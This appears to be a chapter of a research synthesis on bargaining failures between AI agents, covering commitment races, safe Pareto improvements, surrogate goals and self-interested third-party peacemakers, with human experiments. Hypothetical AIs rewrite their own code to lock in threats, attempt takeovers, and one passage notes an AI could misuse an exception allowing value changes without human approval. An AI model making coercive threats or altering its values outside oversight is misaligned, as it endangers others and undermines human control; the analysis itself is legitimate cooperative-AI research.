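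## Two agents that make incompatible demands

The ability to make binding promises would help A and B avoid a preventive war, but it would also let them commit to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, know each other's strength, and expect no change in the balance of power. Each builds a delegate that will demand 60 units and fight if it gets less, and neither can recall its delegate. Each learns only afterwards that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120 units, so the delegates go to war.

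*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives almost the same example, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. They clash because neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after the other makes it.

### Why each agent might demand 60

Game theorists call this kind of dispute Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and whoever swerves loses. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each loses 20 units by fighting, so war is worth 30 units to each. Each delegate either insists on 60 units or is willing to take 40. If both are willing to take 40, they split the stock equally.

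| | B insists on 60 | B will take 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 60 | War: 30 each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| A will take 40 | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |

Suppose A believes that B will insist on 60 units with probability q. A expects 60 − 30q units if it insists and 50 − 10q if it is flexible, so it does better to insist whenever q is below one half. If each agent sees a 30% chance that the other will insist, each expects 51 units from insisting and 47 from being flexible. Both therefore insist and get 30 units each, although neither has reasoned badly.

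War can also occur when both agents' beliefs are accurate. In one equilibrium, each agent insists half the time and knows that the other does too. A quarter of their disputes end in war, and each gets 45 units on average.

A and B don't know each other's demands, but they already agree about how a war would go, so inspecting each other's weapons would not help. If A could show B its commitment before B chose, B would accept 40 units, but B would also like to show A its commitment first.

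Reading each other's programs is not enough for A and B to avoid a fight either. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that programs such as FairBot can cooperate in that game. But mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome for both programs to aim at, whereas A and B each prefer a different peaceful outcome.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates incompatible demands with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Each assistant's owner prefers a different time, and if the assistants choose different times, nobody meets. An owner could submit a program that insists on the owner's favourite time but gives way to any rigid program, meaning one that insists unconditionally. This program gets the favourite time against softer programs and avoids a clash with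 rigid ones. But if each owner expects the other to submit it, each does best to submit a rigid program, and the meeting never happens.

For the same reason, an AI may not want to make its demand revocable. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an AI may fear that a rival will exploit its willingness to back down by demanding more.

### The race to commit first

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI agents could face similar pressure to commit as soon as possible. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, however the threat came about, unless it has a reputation to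 protect.

Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows about its rival when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies its rival may discover that the rival has made a commitment, and then find that its own best response is to submit. It may therefore want to commit before it has learned or thought very much.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's rule allows. The other judges bullying by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from a settlement. When the two AIs meet years later, they go to war.

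The two rules can give nearly the same result. In Tomasik's example of an evenly matched race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, Nash's rule gives the welfarists 60.76 points and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 60.80. If the welfarists had bound themselves to one rule and the ecologists to the other, they could fight over 0.04 points. Each would then expect 50 points instead of more than 60.

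Kokotajlo expects the race to make even capable AIs commit too early, when they may not yet be wise enough to foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. They would see some benefit in thinking for longer, and would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing early.

Others object that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit itself permanently by editing its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. People also do make such threats, especially where no authority stands above them. Some critics think that any AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before it's too late" would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo replies only that it would be unwise to count on this.

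The pressure to commit early should be strongest when an agent expects its rival to see or predict its commitment in time to yield. If B won't learn of A's commitment until after making its own, A gains nothing by hurrying. The race to commit therefore leads to war mainly when each agent expects the other to learn of its commitment in time to yield, and at least one of them is wrong.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could escape its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. The post's author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but a more modest proposal for keeping a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster survived. Not simulating a rival wouldn't prevent the clash between A and B anyway, because they commit without seeing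 each other's demands.

### Refusing some unfair offers

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, originally proposed that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

A later version applies this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other, the responder, either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose there are 100 units and the responder considers 50 fair. If it accepts any offer, proposers will offer it almost nothing. If it refuses every offer below 50, it will get nothing from a proposer that honestly thinks 49.9 is fair.

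Yudkowsky's responder instead accepts an unfair offer with a probability just below 50 divided by the proposer's share. If the proposer keeps 60 units, the responder accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer then averages just under 60 × 5/6 = 50 units, so it gains nothing by asking for more than half. The responder averages about 33. A small disagreement about fairness rarely prevents a deal, because the responder accepts about 98% of the time when the proposer keeps 51.

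Between A and B, refusal means a war worth 30 units to each, so refusal is a weaker punishment and B has to refuse more often. If B accepts with probability p when A keeps 60, A expects 60p + 30(1 − p) units, which is below 50 only if p is below 2/3. If war were worth 45 units to A, p would have to be below 1/3.

People already punish others for demanding too much, though more harshly than Yudkowsky's rule requires. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page, cites experiments in which people divided $10. Responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers, so a proposer could expect to keep about $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 respectively. Under the rule, responders would have accepted about 71% of the $3 offers.

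The rule has no formal derivation, and it takes the idea of a fair share as given. It also wastes part of the prize whenever the agents disagree. Stuart Armstrong had proved that removing every incentive to lie about one's goals requires some waste. In reply to Yudkowsky's original post, he suggested a less wasteful alternative, in which each agent would get the share that the other considers fair for it. If A and B each think they deserve 60 units and the other 40, each gets 40, and 20 units go unused. This is better for both than war. But A's idea of fairness then affects only B's share, so A could threaten to lower B's share without reducing its own.

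Commenters on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which applies Yudkowsky's rule to everyday bargaining, point out that a proposer may have already committed to its offer and be unable to respond to incentives. *Ultimatum Game* argues that an agent should be no more generous to such a rival if someone designed it to be stubborn, because otherwise designers would have a reason to build stubborn agents. This is a good reason to adopt the rule in advance, but A and B still lose units when one of them meets a rival that is already committed.

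The other side also has to trust the random draw. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who led a risk analytics team, told a boss in advance that an average performance rating would mean a 90% chance of staying. The rating was average, so the author rolled a ten-sided die, which the boss never saw, and stayed. Two AI agents that might go to war would need a draw that neither could fake.

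### Trying again after a clash

An agent could also keep its demand but add a second commitment that takes effect only if the demands clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues call a program of this kind a renegotiation program. It works as follows:

1. It reads the other program and checks whether that program can renegotiate too.
2. It works out what would happen if both sides kept to their original demands.
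3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry out that improvement.
4. Otherwise, both keep to their original demands.

The fallback need not be peaceful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents bargain over how much weight a successor will give to each one's values. One demands 50% and the other demands 80%, and by default one of them sets off a doomsday device. Their renegotiation programs replace this with an outcome in which each side attempts a takeover but neither uses the device.

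The programs may not name the same improvement, which would leave the agents with their original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this risk by letting each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks. The programs then choose an outcome that appears in both sets, ruling out any outcome if another shared one is better for both agents.

An agent may refuse an attractive fallback because it changes how the other agent bargains. Suppose A and B could agree to split the stock equally whenever both insist on 60 units. If A insists, B would then get 50 units by insisting too and only 40 by giving way, so B will always insist. If A had expected B to give way, the fallback reduces A's expected share from 60 units to 50, so A will refuse it.

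### Making the clash harmless

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider principals who let delegates play a game for them and cannot predict how the delegates will play. They look for changes to the game that do not alter how the delegates bargain. Let Π(G) be the outcome the delegates reach in a game G. Another game, G*, is a safe Pareto improvement on G if every principal is certain to get at least as much from Π(G*) as from Π(G).

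In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's delegate can claim the desert or give it up, and can do either with or without an army. If both claim it with armies, they fight a devastating war. Since a country with an army can invade one without, both delegates raise armies by default. The countries do better if they instruct both delegates not to raise armies, but to treat both claiming the desert as if it were a war.

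The table applies this idea to A and B. It assumes that they divide the stock equally if their unarmed delegates clash.

| Delegates' choices | What A and B get by default | Scores the instructed delegates pursue | What A and B get under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on 60 | 30 each | 30 each | 50 each |
| Only A insists | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Only B insists | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 |
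| Neither insists | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |

The delegates' scores are the same as before, so B's delegate has no more reason to insist than when a clash meant war. If each delegate insists half the time, A and B each average 50 units instead of 45. Each principal's instruction has to depend on the other's. Otherwise, one principal could send an army against an unarmed rival.

The proof assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever their rival does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption would fail if a delegate bargained harder because it knew the clash was harmless.

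If A and B each expected to win 60 units by insisting on their demands, they could not agree to a 50–50 split instead. Even an agent that did not expect to win 60 units would have a reason to claim that it did. A safe Pareto improvement avoids a dispute over these forecasts because neither agent has to reveal or change its own.

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose B might threaten to destroy A's computers unless A hands over some energy. A could adopt a new goal of keeping a worthless rock intact, and become as willing to give in to a threat against the rock as to one against its computers. If B can destroy the rock with fewer resources, it will threaten the rock instead. B is just as likely to get the energy, but if A refuses, A loses only the rock. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that A need not change its values more broadly, as long as it commits to responding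 to both threats the same way.

A may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. A developer could also rule this out by accident. If an AI must never change its values without human approval, it cannot adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for such cases, but an AI could misuse it if nobody could check whether a new goal was really a surrogate.

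### When agents would accept the change

Making a clash harmless can tempt principals to choose more aggressive delegates, even if each delegate behaves as before. B has a reason to do this if it knows that a clash will bring it 50 units. A can foresee this and refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage their rivals to demand more. It has not settled how an agent would check this, since a developer's expectations could influence decisions made years earlier about training the AI.

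*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a way for A and B to lose as much from a clash as they would from a war, without destroying anything. If both delegates insist on 60, A and B divide the stock peacefully. Each keeps the 30 units that war would have left it, and the remaining 40 go to an outsider such as C, who bought the right to them in advance. If C thinks there is a 25% chance of a clash, that right is worth 10 units, so A and B can each receive 5 units whether or not they clash. A and B must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. C must also have no influence over how they bargain.

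Agents may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common, but it also made agreeing on one harder, because the players could redistribute the gains.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by choosing a renegotiation program, given its beliefs about its rival, if it is certain that the rival will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each agent is willing to accept fallbacks that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The agents don't have to agree on a particular fallback in advance.

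In the game with demands of 60 and 40, an agent's worst payoff from an efficient outcome is 40 units. The guarantee gives each agent at least that much, compared with 30 units from war, even if 20 units go unused. But if the agents could demand the whole stock, the worst efficient outcome would leave an agent with nothing, and the guarantee would not improve on war. The guarantee is most valuable when war would be worse than surrendering everything, as when both sides would be annihilated.

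The no-punishment assumption may not hold. If B is sure of getting 40 units after a clash, it loses nothing by insisting on 60, whereas without that fallback it would have lost 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this problem and thinks A could solve it by offering the fallback only if B does not bargain harder as a result, but it has not yet confirmed this formally. The theorem also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.

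### Language models that read each other's programs

Existing language models cannot usefully read one another's parameters, but they can write short programs to act for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* found that the best models were already good at reasoning about such programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model read its opponent's program, write a program in response, and revise it using the game's results and automatic code tests. The method solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid.

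This suggests that two models could get around the opacity of neural networks in practice by leaving a decision to code that both can read. But these tasks reward working together, so they are weak evidence about agents that want different settlements. In the game between A and B, the best response to a program that always insists on 60 is to take 40. If a model is good at reading and answering its rival's program, the rival would therefore gain by fixing its program first.

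Models may be worse at finding ways to make a clash less harmful. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that the models it had used were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context. This was an informal impression, and newer models may do better. The Center plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would stop them from adopting such an improvement later.

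## A bystander that gains from peace

When A and B cannot settle by themselves, C may be able to stop them from fighting. C does not care how they divide the 100 units, but it would have to live with the aftermath of a fight, and that can be reason enough to step in.

### When intervening is worth the cost

Suppose A and B will certainly fight unless C stops them. Let L be what the fight would cost C, k the cost of intervening, and r the chance that the intervention works. If C stays out, it loses L. If it intervenes, it pays k and still loses L whenever the attempt fails, so it expects to lose k + (1 − r) × L. Intervening is the better choice when

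r × L > k

C should intervene only if the chance of success times C's loss from a fight is greater than its loss from intervening. The condition doesn't include A's and B's losses, so however large they are, they don't affect C's choice unless C cares about them.

In an example with invented numbers, a fight would destroy 30 of the 100 units. C's trade with both agents normally brings it a tenth of whatever they hold, so C gets 10 units in peace and 7 after a fight, which makes L equal to 3. An intervention that uses up 1 unit and works half the time is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 units to C, so C intervenes. If the intervention always worked but used up 4 units, C would stay out, although acting would save the three agents 33 units in total.

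C's expected gain in this example is small. It would fall to zero if a failed intervention also drew C into the fight and made it lose 1 more unit, or if the chance of success were one third instead of one half.

C may also have little idea what that chance is. *Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner 2022), a survey of outside attempts to end armed conflicts, lists successes such as peacekeeping in Bosnia and the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, and failures such as United Nations mediation in Libya, Syria and Yemen. It also reports that researchers have struggled to establish that mediation causes peace at all. The condition above suggests one reason. If mediators step in where they expect to succeed or have most to lose, the disputes they choose will differ from the ones they leave alone, so simply comparing the two groups cannot isolate mediation's effect.

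### What a fight costs a bystander

A fight can hurt C in three ways. C can lose trade, as in the illustration. It can suffer stray damage, for example if A and B destroy a power grid that C also uses. And the winner may turn on C afterwards.

We have good estimates of the first kind of loss for states. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) combines economic data for 60 countries with the locations of wars since 1870. In a war of average intensity, output falls by almost 10% in the country where the fighting happens. It also falls by about 2% in a country that had been importing goods worth 3% of its GDP from that country. Countries that have negligible trade and no shared border with the country at war seem largely unaffected.

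For an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, a 2% loss is $20 billion. By the condition above, a diplomatic effort with a one-in-ten chance of preventing the war would be worth up to $2 billion to that country. A distant country with no trade would have no economic reason to spend anything.

If economies tended to weaken before wars, war might only appear to cause these losses. Federle and colleagues found this weakening before civil wars, but not before wars between states. Their estimates barely changed when they kept only the wars between states that had no short-term economic motive. They also found that a country borders a war in 20% of years and has one on its own soil in only 6%.

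AI agents might trade with each other much more than states do, or hardly at all. An agent that makes its own chips and power would resemble the distant country, and could let other agents fight without losing much.

The danger from the winner is harder to estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the winner then seizes 10 units from C. That adds 1 unit to C's expected loss from the fight and raises the value of the intervention in the illustration from 0.5 units to 1. C may have been safe before the fight only because A and B were each too worried about the other to attack anyone else.

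By the same reasoning, C may care which settlement A and B reach. If they divide the stock with a border, each still has a rival to watch. If they complete a values handshake and build a joint successor, C faces a single agent with all 100 units, which could be more dangerous than the exhausted winner of a war. C might therefore help A and B agree on a border and try to prevent a merger, even though the merger would suit A and B better.

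### What a bystander can gain from a fight

A fight can also benefit C, because it weakens rivals and may leave resources unguarded. C could then conquer the weakened winner, a risk from third powers that Alexander gave as one reason for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs to avoid war.

Suppose the fight in the illustration would let C seize 5 of the 70 units that survive. A and B would then hold 65, so C would get 6.5 from trade and 11.5 in all. This is more than the 10 units it gets in peace, so C prefers to let them fight, even if it could stop them without giving up any units.

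C can stop intervening to keep the peace well before it would prefer a fight. If it could seize 2 units, a fight would leave it with 2 + 6.8 = 8.8 units. It would still prefer peace, but only by 1.2 units, so an intervention that uses up 1 unit and works half the time would no longer be worthwhile. With these numbers, C stops intervening once it could seize about 1.1 units, and starts to prefer a fight at about 3.3.

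Rohner notes that war can be lucrative for some companies, which researchers have measured by looking for unusual movements in share prices. Rohner also concludes that the costs of war to the world tend to far outweigh the private gains. But if the agent best placed to stop a fight is one of the few that profit from it, it will not step in just because everyone else is losing.

It is less clear whether any bystander countries profit from war overall. In a draft of their study, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024) reported that war could raise output in very distant countries. In the published version, they describe countries that neither border the country at war nor trade much with it only as largely unaffected.

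Formal models of war allow for both kinds of bystander. In *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017), a third party receives a steady payoff, positive or negative, for as long as two others fight. If the payoff is negative, a bystander that waits to see how bad the fight will be may find that too little of the loss can still be prevented. Suppose C loses half a unit in each period of a fight that it expects to last six periods. The intervention that takes 1 unit from C and works half the time is worthwhile only if C would lose more than 2 units in the rest of the fight. After two periods, C expects to lose only 2 more units, so it no longer has a reason to act.

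*War and Peace* (2015) models a self-interested third party that may make peace, break it, or do neither. The third party can break the peace by helping one side attack, so a bystander with a stake in who wins is a separate danger.

### Paying for peace

A and B may be able to pay C to act. In the first illustration, their surplus is 30 units, so together they would pay at most 30 for an intervention that was certain to work. If the intervention works half the time, they would pay at most 15 units in advance, or 30 if they pay only when it succeeds.

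Even a bystander that would profit from the fight may intervene if the rivals offer it enough. Suppose C could seize 5 units and so expects 11.5 from watching. A and B promise it 5 units if its intervention brings peace. If it does, C gets those 5 units plus 9.5 from trade with A and B, which still hold 95, for a total of 14.5. Intervening uses up 1 unit and has an even chance of success, so C expects 0.5 × 14.5 + 0.5 × 11.5 − 1 = 12 units, which is more than it expects from watching. When the attempt succeeds, A and B keep 95 units between them instead of the 65 that a fight would leave.

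A and B would not need C if they could make any deal they liked, so paying C makes sense only if it can supply something they lack. Rohner matches types of outside help to causes of war. Mediation can improve information flow, military guarantees can protect a weaker party that would otherwise have no reason to trust a treaty, and economic help can make peace more valuable relative to fighting. For AI agents, C might inspect B's strength without telling A where B is weak, or hold B's future payments so that B cannot refuse to make them after growing stronger.

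C could also use its own resources to keep the peace. In the example of a rival about to grow stronger, A got 150 units from war and at most 130 from peace. If C gave A slightly more than 20 units, A would no longer attack. C would do this only if it would lose more than 20 units in the war. If A and B had each bound themselves to demand 51 of the 100 units, C could supply the missing 2 to avoid losing 3 in a war. It would not supply the missing 20 if they had each demanded 60. If A and B expected C to cover any shortfall, they would have a reason to demand more.

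Paying C brings back the problem of commitment. If A and B pay in advance, C can take the units without intervening. If they promise to pay afterwards, they may have no reason to pay once they are at peace. C can also overstate how much it needs to be paid, and if it is the only possible peacemaker, it could hold out for most of the surplus. If several bystanders could keep the peace, they would compete and bring the payment down.

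Experiments on payments between disputants suggest that people manage this somewhat better than theory predicts. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, one party could offer the other a payment to avoid a contest costly to both. Theory predicts that binding offers will always prevent the contest and that non-binding ones never will. Binding offers did reduce conflict, but 30% of the people who received one rejected it. Non-binding offers also helped, though less. Offers were more equal than the theory predicts, as in the ultimatum game. The participants were paying each other rather than a peacemaker, but C would have the same reasons to doubt a promise of payment.

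### Several bystanders

Having more bystanders can make an intervention less likely. Suppose each bystander would lose 3 units from the fight, and any one of them could certainly prevent it by giving up 1 unit. A lone bystander would intervene, because doing so would leave it 2 units better off. If there were two, each would prefer that the other intervene, a problem game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma.

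In some equilibria, one bystander acts and the rest rely on it, but nothing in the game determines which one. If the bystanders cannot coordinate and all behave alike, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting. A bystander loses 1 if it acts and 3 if nobody acts, so the chance that none of the others will act must be one in three. That chance determines how often each bystander acts.

| Number of bystanders | Chance that a given one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
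|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% |

As the number of bystanders grows, the chance that none of them acts approaches one third. They may also waste effort, because sometimes two or more intervene when one would be enough.

The case is harder when intervening takes more resources than any one bystander would save. If stopping the fight uses 5 units, no bystander will do it alone to save 3, although ten of them would together save 30. Agents that can make binding conditional promises could solve this by each committing to contribute half a unit if the other nine do the same. They could also agree before any dispute begins which of them will act first. Both solutions require the bystanders to negotiate with each other, and they may have private information and incompatible demands of their own.

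### The Peacemaker Game

The best direct evidence on self-interested peacemakers comes from experiments with people. *Selfish third parties act as peacemakers by transforming conflicts and promoting cooperation* (Halevy and Halali, 2015) introduced the Peacemaker Game, in which two disputants each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and a third party chooses whether to intervene. Intervening adds side payments that reward cooperation and penalise competition. It also puts the third party at risk, because its earnings then depend on what the disputants do.

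Side payments can change a dispute. For example, in the weapons game from the first section, A and B both arm and get 1 point each instead of 3. (These payoffs are not from the experiments.) Suppose C promises 2 points to any agent that stays unarmed.

| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A stays unarmed | 5 each | A gets 2, B gets 4 |
| A arms | A gets 4, B gets 2 | 1 each |

Each agent now does better by staying unarmed, whatever the other does. Suppose an unarmed peace is worth 6 points to C and any other result is worth nothing. If both agents stay unarmed, C gives them 4 points in total and has a net gain of 2. But if one agent arms anyway, C gives 2 points to the other and gets nothing in return. C would face this risk with agents that make mistakes, hold grudges or doubt that C will give them the points.

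*What Makes Third Parties Intervene in a Conflict?*, which Lee (2015) wrote for Stanford's business school, describes one of the six experiments. Halevy and Halali assigned 506 people to be disputants or third parties and varied what the third parties stood to gain or lose. Some could only gain by intervening, some could only lose, some could do either, and some received a fixed amount whatever they did. More than 80% of those who could only gain intervened, compared with fewer than 8% of those who could only lose.

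This is roughly what the condition for intervention predicts, though a few people intervened at a certain loss and up to a fifth passed up a free gain. Halevy and Halali also found that reducing the risk to third parties greatly increased intervention and left everyone better off. Some bystanders in the riskier versions had therefore stayed out of disputes they could have helped resolve.

Across the experiments, disputants cooperated more often than third parties intervened. The possibility of intervention made disputants more cooperative, whether they were individuals or groups. Lee reports that cooperation rose further as intervention became more likely.

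C can therefore also benefit by deterring fights, which the condition for a single intervention does not count. Suppose C's known willingness to step in lowers the chance of a fight from 60% to 40%. With 3 units at stake, that is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units to C before it has done anything. But A and B must believe that C would act, and they can check this if they know how much C would lose by intervening. They would not believe a threat that meant giving up 4 units to save 3 unless C had bound itself to carry it out.

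Halevy and Halali also asked 206 employees to describe a conflict they had witnessed between two colleagues. Those who had stayed out of it saw greater drawbacks to intervening, such as the risk of losing their job, and smaller benefits, such as higher standing among their colleagues, than those who had stepped in. This is weaker evidence than the game, because people who did nothing may later exaggerate the risks to justify staying out.

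A bystander's interests can also influence whom it rewards and punishes. *Self-serving reward and punishment* describes an experiment in which a third player could respond to another player's generous or selfish act. When third players' earnings rose with the selfish player's, half of them did not punish the selfishness. When their earnings conflicted with a generous player's, one in three left that player with nothing.

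### Peace that outlasts the peacemaker

Testing whether peace lasts after the third party leaves takes more than one round. In *Third parties promote cooperative norms in repeated interactions* (Nakashima, Halali and Halevy, 2017), adversaries and third parties played the Peacemaker Game for 60 rounds, for a total of 7,200 decisions. Third parties could intervene only in the earlier part of the game in one condition, and only in the later part in the other.

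Third parties who could intervene early often did, and the adversaries kept cooperating after intervention was no longer possible. Third parties who had to wait intervened less often, but when they did, they still increased cooperation despite the adversaries' history of competing.

Adversaries were also more likely to cooperate after a round in which the third party had intervened, and third parties were more likely to intervene after a round in which at least one adversary had cooperated. Third parties were therefore less likely to intervene when both adversaries had just competed, which is when the adversaries most needed a peacemaker.

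A lasting effect makes early intervention much more valuable to C. Suppose that A and B would have the same dispute five times, and that C would lose 3 units from each fight. An intervention with a 50% chance of preventing all five fights is worth up to 7.5 units to C, compared with 1.5 if it could prevent only one. Assuming that the effect lasts is optimistic for idealised agents, because they would keep cooperating after C left only if neither could gain by returning to competition.

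### Paying a third party to punish

More recent experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found that people became less cooperative when a third party could earn money by punishing them.

The first player in these experiments received $20 and either kept it all or gave half to a second player. A third player, the punisher, could then take $5 or $10 from the first player, but nobody received the money taken. Some punishers received a bonus for punishing, and the first player knew whether the punisher was one of them.

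In the first experiment, with 950 people, about 58% of first players shared when there was no punisher and about 59% when there was an unpaid one. With a paid punisher, only about 49% did. (These rates follow from the average earnings that Alam and Rai report for the second player, who received either $10 or nothing.)

A second experiment ran for 12 rounds. Payment made punishers more likely to punish selfish players (72% of the time, compared with 51%). But paid punishers also punished people who had shared more often than unpaid punishers did (23% compared with 8%). Cooperation fell in the first round with paid punishers, before they had punished anyone, so the drop was not just a reaction to unfair treatment.

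Alam and Rai attribute the effect to what people infer from punishment. If a punisher earns money by punishing, the first player can't tell whether sharing will protect them from punishment, or whether anyone in the game still expects people to share. In a third experiment, the punisher always punished selfishness and never punished sharing. Cooperation rose over eight rounds with both paid and unpaid punishers, but the gap between the two did not close. The most helpful change was a rule in a fourth experiment that let punishers punish only people who had kept everything. It increased sharing overall, especially when the punishers were paid.

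People do not seem to expect this. When second players could choose, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% chose an unpaid one and 33% chose none. With the most popular kind of paid punisher, who could remove $10, their expected payoff was $4.73, compared with $5.84 without a punisher.

In the Peacemaker Game, third parties with something to gain did well when the disputants cooperated. In Alam and Rai's game, paid punishers instead received a bonus for each punishment, whether or not the other player deserved it, so they gained from having someone to punish.

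Punishment in these experiments was also never strong enough to make sharing more profitable than keeping the money. At the punishment rates in the second experiment, a first player facing a paid punisher who could remove $10 would average about $12.80 by keeping the money and $7.70 by sharing it. Even in the third experiment, where punishment was perfectly targeted, both choices left the first player with $10. Players who shared must have had other reasons, such as fairness, and paying the punisher seems to have weakened those reasons. The experiments do not show what would happen if a paid punisher could impose a fine large enough to make sharing more profitable.

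A and B should therefore pay C for peace, not for each intervention. If each intervention cost C 1 unit and they paid it 2, C would gain 1 unit even when the intervention failed, and it would gain more if A and B quarrelled more often. If they paid only when peace held, C would earn nothing from a failed intervention.

### From people to AI agents

All the participants in these games were people, and Alam and Rai recruited only in the United States. The condition for intervention applies to any agent that maximises expected utility, but the rates of 80% and 8% do not. An idealised AI agent would intervene whenever it expected to gain and never when it expected to lose. Its intervention might still benefit people or other agents it does not care about, as long as it would lose enough from a fight between A and B.

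Some of the reaction to paid punishers should carry over to idealised agents as well. Such an agent would use a punisher's motives to predict what the punisher will do, though it would not resent them. If A knows that C earns a fee for each fine, A should expect C to fine it even when it behaves well, so A gains less from behaving well. A rule that prevents C from punishing agents that have kept the peace would help by protecting that gain. But someone has to enforce the rule on C, which may be difficult if C is stronger than A and B.

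The effect on people's sense of what is normal or fair is less certain to carry over to AI agents. Language models learn from human writing and might imitate how people respond, but an agent that cared only about its own payoff would not.

Existing models may also respond weakly to incentives that would motivate a person. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not write better essays for outcomes they ranked more highly, so telling a model that it will benefit from peace may not make it a more active peacemaker. Training could have a stronger effect. Rewarding a model for each dispute it handled could produce something like the paid punisher, whereas rewarding it for disputes that end peacefully would bring it closer to the third party that could only gain.

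## A third party that makes a fight more likely

A third party can also prevent a settlement. If C has its own view of how the dispute should end, any two of the three agents could go to war, so a settlement has to be better than each of these wars.

Suppose A, B and C must all follow the same rule, such as a limit on how fast any agent may improve itself. The possible rules lie on a line from 0 to 1. A wants 0, C wants 0.5 and B wants 1, and each agent's loss is the distance between the rule they adopt and the one it wants. The three are equally strong. Fighting adds 0.1 to each participant's loss, and the winner imposes the rule it wants on all three.

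Without C, a war between A and B would be equally likely to end at 0 or 1. Each would expect to lose 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so both would accept any rule between 0.4 and 0.6. With C present, A can fight C instead. That war would end at 0 or 0.5, so A expects to lose only 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and will refuse any rule above 0.35. By the same reasoning, B will refuse any rule below 0.65.

| Agents in the dispute | Rules that all of them accept |
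|---|---|
| A and C | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| C and B | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| A, B and C | none |

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) models war between states on the idea that three states may be unable to agree even when any two of them (a dyad) could. The model leaves out the usual causes of war. Every state knows how strong the others are, what they want and what they would lose by fighting, and no state can break an agreement once all three accept it. Poor negotiation can't be the cause either, because the procedure for making offers picks a peaceful outcome whenever one exists, as a neutral mediator would.

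### When the outsider joins

The table assumes that an outsider lets the other two fight and then lives under the winner's rule. Gallop adds a later stage in which the outsider can join the fight, which changes the result.

If A attacks C and B stays out, the rule will be 0 or 0.5, and B expects to lose 0.75. If B joins, each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning, and B expects to lose 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it joins. A therefore expects to lose 0.6 if it attacks C, and will accept any rule up to 0.6. By the same reasoning, B will accept any rule from 0.4 upwards, so all three can settle on 0.5. Gallop sees the same kind of deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China expects the United States to intervene if it invades Taiwan.

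Deterrence fails if the outsider would lose too much by fighting. In another of Gallop's examples, A still wants 0 and B wants 1, but C wants 0.1. C is three times as strong as either of the others, but fighting would do it 0.5 worth of damage. If A attacks C, B joins the war, and A expects to lose 0.36. If B attacks A, C stays out because it would lose 0.7 by joining and only 0.5 by watching. B then expects to lose 0.6. A will therefore accept no settlement above 0.36 and B will accept none below 0.4, so no settlement is acceptable to both.

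| Outcome | A's loss | C's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
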